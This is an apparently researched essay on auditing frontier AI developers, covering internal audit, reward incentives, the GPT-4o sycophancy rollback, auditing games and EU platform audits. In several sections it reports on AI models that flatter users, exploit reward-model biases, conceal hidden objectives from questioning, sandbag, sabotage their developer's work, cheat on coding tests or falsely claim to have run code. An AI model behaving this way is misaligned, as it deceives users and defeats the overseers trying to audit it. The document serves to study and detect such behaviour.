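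An invented example in the paper shows what internal auditors might find. In it, the company's routine deletion schedule has erased conversation data that investigators needed after an incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days, and their report names a manager responsible for the fix. This is less dramatic than discovering that a model can help build a weapon, but without those records the company may never learn why an incident happened, and an outsider who tested only the model could not notice that they were missing.

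### Staffing and timing

An in-house audit team knows the company well and can follow up on its recommendations for years. Sensitive material also stays on the company's own systems. But few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. The obvious recruits are on the safety team, and they would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had recently helped design.

A company could instead outsource its whole internal audit function, which is quicker. Monzo, a British online bank, did this in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. But a frontier developer would have to share its secrets much more widely, and an audit firm that also sells consulting has a reason to keep its client happy.

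Gomez and colleagues favour a hybrid in which an internal chief audit executive controls the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The executive could restrict the most sensitive evidence to internal staff and give the specialists only checked answers to their questions. That would protect the evidence but reduce the independence the specialists were brought in to provide.

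The usual audit schedule may also be too slow for AI models. In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so three or four releases could pass between annual audits. They think annual audits suit governance and the more stable systems. Models and fast-changing controls may need more frequent checks, especially after a serious incident, and a rapid review of six to eight weeks could address unexpected problems. Automated tools could continuously check things like logs and access controls, but the tools would also need auditing.

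Every audit takes time from the people who would otherwise be improving the safeguards, so more auditing is not always better. Updating the audit plan takes much less time, and a plan written in the summer of 2025 would have been out of date by winter. In August of that year, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work.

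### What internal auditors can see

The IIA's standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At a frontier developer, that could include model weights, which would be disastrous in the wrong hands. Gomez and colleagues therefore divide information into four types and set auditors' access to each type according to its risk.

Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is the least sensitive, and auditors need it even to plan their work. Procedural information describes how the controls are meant to operate. Operational information, which comes from interviews and incident records, can reveal that staff do something quite different. At Boeing, for example, audits found that workers were systematically not following written procedures, a problem that reading the procedures alone would not have revealed.

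Technical information, including weights, logs and detailed test results, is the most sensitive. Gomez and colleagues suggest two tiers of auditor. Generalists would read policies and governance records on ordinary company systems. Technical specialists would examine the weights and red-teaming logs in a "clean room", an environment with no outside network connection and no way to export data. Companies can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they see, as when OpenAI let the evaluator Apollo Research read a restricted number of its models' private reasoning traces. If even restricted access is too risky, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

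### What frontier developers have in place

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, including accountability practices. The White House accord also calls for an internal team and a board committee. However, the oversight that companies describe is mostly second-line.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of implementing it. This officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of possible breaches. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake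 in the company. They need approval from the board and the Trust only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks from other companies' AI.

Someone who approves releases cannot audit them independently. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it implements the policy, but the commitment does not specify who will carry it out or who will receive the results. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether it followed its main procedures but does not assess whether its decisions were sound.

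The reporting channels are more developed. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk reports, so many people could object if the public version is misleading. However, none of them has the job of looking for problems, as an auditor would.

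An internal auditor could also test a company's controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, has a section on the review that takes place before the company starts using a model internally. An auditor could check whether every model went through that review and whether the review ever changed a decision.

An internal auditor who reports to the board would be only as independent as the board itself. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. But Anthropic's president chairs the board, and its chief executive is also a member. The founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule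 the Trust.

The filing also describes a board safety and risk committee. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, calls the company's safeguards substantive but asks how management, the board and the Trust would settle a disagreement about delaying a release. Sharma wants every company to record who overrode a pause, and why, before the release goes ahead. A governance auditor would then have a specific record to check.

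The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It urged the company to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. When OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included the company's chief scientist and head of security (Carrier Management, 2024), who were to evaluate safety practices for which they were partly responsible. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board body with the authority to delay releases.

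### Whether employees can judge their employer

An internal auditor is paid by the company and may own shares in it. At a frontier developer, those shares could be worth far more than the auditor's salary. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Reporting to the board protects an auditor from a manager who wants to suppress a finding, unless the board wants to suppress it too.

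On the other hand, insiders can find problems that outsiders would probably miss. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the scaling policy and found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Omissions like this can make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. A reader who saw only the scores would have been unlikely to notice.

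The same review shows why independence matters. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. These decisions may well have been sensible, but a proper internal audit unit would have ensured that the people who judged the lapses were not the people responsible for them.

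Internal auditors can start work before release, although companies have discovered some of their own AI agents' misconduct long after it happened. Raji and colleagues point to finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals as industries where internal audits have helped to control risk. Those industries also have regulators and outside inspectors, so it is hard to tell how much internal audit contributed. Nobody has comparable evidence for frontier AI.

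The case for internal audit is therefore strongest when the report is for the board. Directors need someone other than the chief executive to tell them whether the safeguards work, and an auditor who is paid by the company and owns its shares is still much better than none. The public has less reason to trust internal audit because it may never see the report. For example, Anthropic dropped METR's check on how the company divides computing power between safety and capabilities. An internal auditor with the access that the IIA expects could probably have finished that check and reported the result to the board, but outsiders might not have learned about it.

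## Checking what a model is rewarded for

An auditor with that kind of access could also examine how the company trains its models. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) suggested that auditors assess the design of a training run before it begins and analyse how its incentives might change a model's tendencies.

The auditor would find out what earns a high score in training, predict which behaviour would score best, and then test whether the model has learned it. For a chatbot, the first step is to ask for every reward signal, its weight, where the scores come from, and what has changed since the last version. Some scores may come from a reward model, an AI model that developers train to predict how people would rate a reply. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it, so the auditor should test the reward model too.

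### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a formal method for making the prediction. They represent a situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The diagram has three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes are the choices that the AI system makes, such as which reply to give.
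- Chance nodes are the other facts that matter, such as what the user believes. (The paper calls them structure nodes.)
- Utility nodes are the rewards, such as a thumbs-up. No arrows lead out of them.

An arrow into a decision node means the system has the information from the arrow's source when it chooses. An optimal policy is a way of choosing that gives the highest total reward on average.

The diagram can show whether a system might gain by influencing something. Suppose the system could choose how its decision affects some variable X, while its decision affected everything else as before. If that choice would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. In symbols, the condition is

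E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where U is the total reward and o is what the system observes. X_d is the value that X would take if the system made some other decision d, and U(X_d) is the reward if X took that value but the actual decision stayed the same.

An auditor can rule out an incentive without calculating these quantities. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision cannot affect X, or X cannot affect the reward, the system has nothing to gain by controlling X. If the path exists, some set of probabilities and rewards would create the incentive, but the real ones may not. A path therefore gives an auditor a reason to run tests but does not prove that there is a problem.

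Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. For example, if emotional people are easier to predict, it might get more clicks by making users emotional. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of what the user originally liked. The system could still earn more by finding posts that suit the user, but not by changing the user's opinions.

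The same analysis applies to a chatbot rewarded for users' approval. Its replies affect how users feel about themselves, and people who feel good may be more likely to press thumbs-up. That path gives the chatbot a possible incentive to influence their feelings. A reward for accuracy has no such path, because making someone feel clever does not make an answer correct. The developer could remove users' feelings from the reward by having independent raters score the replies, but the chatbot might then learn to impress the raters.

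Replacing live approval with a prediction of it is riskier than it looks. Everitt and colleagues warn that their click predictor must estimate what the user would have clicked on if earlier posts had not influenced the user's opinions. A reward model trained on ordinary thumbs-up data would probably fail a similar condition, because some of the ratings would come from people who had just read flattery. The diagram might show no path through the user's feelings even though the reward model had learned to reward the effects of those feelings.

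The paper also defines a "response incentive", which exists when every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some fact. This can be desirable, as when a system responds to its shutdown button. With flattery, the relevant fact is the user's opinion. If a chatbot's reward depends only on whether it gets a sum right, it gains nothing by taking into account what the user thinks the answer is. If the reward also depends on approval, it can gain by doing so. An auditor can test for this by asking the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and checking whether the answer changes. Running the test on versions of the model from before and after a change in the reward would help show whether the new reward caused the flattery.

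The method has limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot compare the strength of two incentives, it depends on someone drawing the causes correctly, and it works badly when relationships change over time. Its definitions also describe optimal behaviour, which real training may never reach, so a chatbot could have an incentive to flatter but never learn to do it.

### When flattery pays

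To judge how strong an incentive is, an auditor needs numbers. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Helpfulness has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, so the totals are:

- Candid: 0.9 + 0.6w
- Flattering: 0.5 + 0.9w

Flattery reduces the reward for helpfulness by 0.4 and increases the reward for approval by 0.3w, where w is the weight on approval and helpfulness has a weight of 1. Flattery therefore raises the total reward when w is above 4/3, which is when approval makes up more than about 57% of the total weight.

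But a real model can choose from more than two replies. It might also learn to mention the plan's main flaw while surrounding it with praise. Suppose this softened reply scores 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.8 for approval.

| Weight on approval | Candid | Softened | Flattering | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.40 | Softened |
| 4/3 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 1.70 | Softened |
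| 2 | 2.10 | 2.45 | 2.30 | Softened |
| 4 | 3.30 | 4.05 | 4.10 | Flattering |

The softened reply scores higher than the candid one once the weight on approval passes 0.25, and pure flattery scores highest only above 3.5. An auditor who compared only the candid reply and pure flattery would conclude that a weight of 1 was safe, although it would already have made the model less candid.

Knowing the weights is also not enough. If users disliked criticism more and gave the candid reply only 0.3 for approval, flattery would beat it at any weight above 2/3 instead of 4/3. The auditor therefore needs to see how real replies score on each signal, preferably for many kinds of question. Flattery may be a bigger risk in personal advice than in arithmetic, because bad advice is often harder to mark down than a wrong sum.

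### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which it later withdrew, shows how such a shift can get through a long list of checks. The update included a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to the chatbot's memory, and fresher data. OpenAI thought memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Its account gives no figures for the reward weights, so outsiders cannot tell how far the balance moved. But adding a signal can have the same effect as increasing the weight on approval, because the primary signal then makes up less of the total.

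Sycophancy was already a known risk. In October 2023, Anthropic had published a study suggesting that human feedback contributes to it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it, and the company's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its launch process.

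| Check before launch | What it covered | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good, and the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list and some worried more about tone and style |
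| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Flattery can harm a user who has no bad intentions |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between versions and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it |

The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a trial that uses them, and the good result will look like independent confirmation. An auditor who knew about the new signal could have pointed this out and asked for a test that did not depend on users' approval.

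OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions one night to reduce the flattery, then began withdrawing the update the next day. Restoring the previous version took about a day. The episode was short, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user metrics looked good. It planned to let some users try certain models early and give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the changes to be minor. Its first statement had also promised changes to training. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes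 experts who saw no easy fix, which is unsurprising if the problem comes partly from what users reward. To check whether OpenAI kept these promises, an auditor would need the launch records, to see whether a bad result had ever delayed a release, and the current reward weights, to see whether the incentive was still there.

### Searching for a hidden objective

People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A model that had learned many small ways to score well with its reward model, and to hide this, would be harder to catch. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment testing whether auditors could catch such a model.

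VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what people wanted. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate whether or not it belongs in the dish, and taught the model about them. Then they trained the model to conceal its objective when asked. This work took several months.

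Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The researchers had trained it to keep the secret only when speaking as an assistant, and when it spoke as a user it sometimes revealed everything. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found features that became active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even when the question was harmless.

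The result supports giving auditors more than query access, but it comes from one model and four teams, which may have differed in skill. The training data also made the search easier, because the researchers had taught the model its biases partly through documents that described them. A team that searched the data could therefore find something close to an explanation. A company that created a bad incentive by accident would have no such documents.

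Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. They trained it on the same documents, then trained it to prefer replies that exploited more of the biases, and finally trained it to resist questioning. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with the reward model, not just the specific habits it was trained on.

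Their model was less likely than Anthropic's to reveal the biases. Making Anthropic's model write the user's message had revealed something about them in 1.2% of samples, but this almost never worked with the new model. The researchers found one internal feature that became active when the model exploited several quite different biases, but they were unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not already know the answer.

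Even auditors with good access can fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which ones, although it could examine the models' internal activity and train them further.

### Automated auditing agents

Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat one of these games once they know the answer. AI agents can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run the same audit many times and measure how often it succeeds.

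In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents. The first investigated the model from the hidden-objective experiment, using conversation, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often got stuck on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Because they had also used this experiment to develop the agent, these rates may not carry over to other models.

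The second agent built tests for behaviours that researchers specified, such as sycophancy. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. An auditor could use this kind of agent after predicting what a reward will encourage. The third agent held hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

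In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents about it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used another AI model to write varied opening text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. For these models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chatting by more than about two percentage points.

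The scoring was fairly generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The agent could also assume there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to consider that a model may have no serious flaw. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might do better.

Flattery was among the easier behaviours to find, because the models flattered people in ordinary replies. The agent usually needed no special tools.

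Access to a model's internal activity helps only if the auditor knows how to use it, and the agents sometimes missed the right answer despite having useful evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An interpretability tool showed features related to competitive programming, a useful clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

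Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. An agent using this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best method, which suggests a much smaller lead.

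The add-on was more impressive on the rebuilt hidden-objective model. It revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two for the model alone. But it never revealed that the model's objective was to score well with a reward model, so an auditor would still have had to work out the incentive that connected these strange habits.

Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it runs before releasing its models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from tests of the five models. A human auditor was then given two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

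The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of results. The person found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A company that gave its board only the averages could therefore miss clear evidence that its own audit had already collected. The test was also made easier because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

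### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Nearly all these success rates come from tests in which researchers planted the flaws, because they can count what an audit missed only if they know what was there. Anthropic's agents, for instance, have found unexpected behaviour in its real models, but nobody knows how much the agents missed.

The hidden objective was partly realistic, because models do exploit biases in real reward models, and Sheshadri and colleagues point to sycophancy as a common result. But developers do not normally use documents to teach a model its flaws, or train it to deny them. Training the model to deny its planted flaws probably makes them harder to find than something like GPT-4o's flattery, which nobody had trained the model to hide.

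Other differences make planted flaws easier to find. *AuditBench* acknowledges that narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave recognisable traces inside a model, whereas a flaw that develops over a long and varied training process may be more diffuse. The introspection add-on also did worse when the behaviour was already in the model the researchers built it on. In two such cases it reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when they introduced the behaviour afterwards.

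Unrealistic test conversations could also reveal to a model that it is being audited. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored how hard it was to tell audits of coding agents from real use. Giving the auditing agent real codebases, tools and instructions raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic tests.

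Some of the best evidence on natural flaws comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a model to copy blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of the model. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that starts from scratch.

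Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Another group had found prompts that triggered these false claims, but only through a very large search. Kane and colleagues compared training that could change only 5% of the adjustable parameters with training that could change all of them. The limited training produced 64% of the full effect for false claims about running code, but none of it for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had looked for and not found. The method also distinguished Gemma3-27b-it, a model that expresses apparent distress in long conversations, from two models that do not.

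Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and using it requires the ability to train the model. The auditor does not need to know which situation triggers a behaviour, but does need to suspect the behaviour to write the examples. Knowing what the developer rewarded would help the auditor decide what to suspect. For example, an auditor who had seen the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's update could have started by looking for flattery.

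## Checking what the product and the company are rewarded for

To find out why OpenAI wanted to reward its model for users' approval, an auditor would have to look beyond training to the incentives that shape how the company runs ChatGPT and earns money from it. These deployment incentives include launch metrics, advertising revenue, staff pay and deadlines.

An auditor can inspect a product from inside by reading the company's records and code, or from outside by recording what the product shows people.

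| Evidence | What inspection can reveal | What outside measurement can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Launch criteria | Which results would block a release, and whether any ever has | Whether a released feature has faults that the criteria should have caught |
| Metrics used in experiments on users | Which numbers decided between versions, and which harms nobody measured | Very little, since outsiders rarely know that an experiment is running |
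| Ranking objectives | What the system predicts, and how much each prediction counts | What the ranking promotes, compared with a neutral order |
| Advertising rules | Who changed the rules and why, and whether the model can see the ads | Which ads appear, beside what, and to whom |

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, are the best-documented case. Many of them predict how the user will react to each item and combine the predictions into a score. If a system gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, a quarrelsome post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 10 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.60. A pleasant post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like scores 0.40, so the quarrelsome post ranks higher even though users are three times as likely to like the pleasant one.

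An inspector could read those weights in the code, but the code would not show how often quarrelsome posts win in practice, because that depends on what people write and how others react. Measuring this requires either test accounts or real users who agree to share what they see. Test accounts allow clean comparisons, since two can be identical except for the age they declare, but they do not behave quite like people. Real users give more realistic data, although those who volunteer may be unusual.

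### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In one of the most careful outside measurements, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied real Twitter users a few months before the platform became X (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Around that time, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes.

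In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The recent tweets already reflect each person's choice of whom to follow, so comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm adds to that choice.

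The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the chronological ones, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's choices, readers felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

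Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a team that judged the ranking by time spent would have counted it as a success, even though it chose political tweets that users wanted less.

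One remedy is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering about twenty tweets for each person, which made the feeds less angry and less partisan. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A further simulation worked better by ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two were equally popular. The experiments on flattering chatbots also showed that users' stated preferences are an imperfect target.

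The study covered one short period and could not establish lasting effects. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. The evidence is therefore much stronger for what Twitter's algorithm selected than for how it affected people.

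### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires inspection from inside. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must undergo an independent audit at its own expense, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. The audits must take place at least once a year.

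The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties under the law, several of which concern recommender systems and advertising. A platform must explain the main factors in its recommendations and offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. It may not use profiling to target ads at minors. It must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children, elections or mental well-being. Checking this last duty comes closest to an audit of incentives, because the platform must consider how its ranking and advertising contribute to each risk.

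The law requires auditors to be independent and to have expertise in risk management and algorithms, and the company must give them all relevant data. Their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but no rule sets how much is enough. For each duty, the auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Any opinion other than a plain positive must include recommendations. Auditors have also issued "disclaimers", declining to reach a conclusion. The companies publish the audit reports and their own responses.

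The results appear to be improving. KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits itself, calculated that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Most platforms still had at least one negative conclusion. The magazine Compact (2026) counted 18 of 19 in the first year and 19 of 23 in the second.

KPMG's three categories add up to 100% in each year, so they apparently leave out the disclaimers, which could make the trend misleading. Suppose auditors give 72 positive opinions, 17 with comments and 11 negative. If they later replace five of the negative opinions with disclaimers, 6 of the remaining 95 are negative, or about 6%, and the positive share rises to 76% without any platform having improved. It is unclear how much of the real change happened this way, but it did happen at X.

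X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the management of systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of the influence of its recommender systems, advertising and use of data. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing an ongoing European Commission investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

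### What the auditors left out

Auditors commonly withheld an opinion during an investigation. The accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, arguing that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no basis for this in the law and points out that these are the duties where an independent check would be most useful. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

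The audits covered recommender systems only slightly better. EY checked that the main factors in YouTube's documentation and code matched the ones YouTube had published. But EY stated that it was giving no opinion or assurance about how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. An auditor could therefore confirm that a platform ranks videos by predicted viewing time, as it says it does, without considering whether rewarding viewing time is harmful.

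Holznagel also criticises the standards that auditors applied. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY used the legal text itself as its criteria and sometimes added Meta's own definition where a term was vague. Campaign groups had complained that when users chose a feed without profiling, Facebook and Instagram did not keep that setting. EY did not raise the problem in its report, perhaps because it had never worked out what a genuine choice would require.

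Without shared definitions, audit results depend partly on which firm does the work, as *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) observes of the first round. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) finds the same inconsistency in the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and traces it to methods that accountants developed for financial records and computer controls. A payment approval procedure that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender system keeps changing in response to its users.

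Test accounts can reveal problems that an auditor would miss by only confirming that a feature exists. TikTok, for example, tells users why it recommends a video. Researchers found that it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record how the algorithm responds, and they use the ban on profiling minors for advertising as an example. In a simple version, an auditor could set up several accounts with a declared age of 15, have half of them watch football videos and the other half cookery videos, and compare the ads. If the football accounts got more ads for football boots, that would suggest the platform was using minors' viewing to target ads. The auditor would need many accounts, because ads vary by chance and even the length of a session can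 change the result.

The auditors' caution is partly understandable, because the duties on systemic risk are new and there is no agreed standard for a good enough assessment. The reports have revealed some of the companies' internal thresholds. For example, Facebook starts to suspend users for posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

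The third round of reports was still coming out at the beginning of December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Pornhub had again failed FTI's audit on protecting minors. FTI rejected the company's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. So an auditor paid by the platform can still reach a conclusion the platform dislikes, but Pornhub has refused to change its policy two years in a row.

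### Advertising in chatbots

These audits will soon extend to chatbots. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and ChatGPT's extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No DSA audit of ChatGPT exists yet.

Even then, the audit may miss much of what people use ChatGPT for. The designation is based on the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites websites but would have no duty to look at the conversations in which flattery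 and dependence develop.

The audit will cover advertising, which has grown quickly. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which was by then available in 89 countries.

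ChatGPT shows ads below its answers to people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Under OpenAI's policy, ads are clearly labeled and do not influence the answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares this policy with those of other companies. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI picks ads to fit the current conversation and does not use past chats or memories.

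An auditor would also need to check which version of the rules was in force. During its first test, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers could fail in two ways. The model might see an ad and lean towards the product. An inspector could rule this out by confirming that ads never enter the text the model reads. Advertising revenue might also gradually change what OpenAI trains the model to do, for instance by leading it to reward conversations that end in a purchase. To check for that, an inspector would need to see the company's training rewards and launch metrics over a long period. Outsiders have no chronological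 timeline to compare a chatbot with, but they could ask the same questions on plans with and without ads, if both use the same model.

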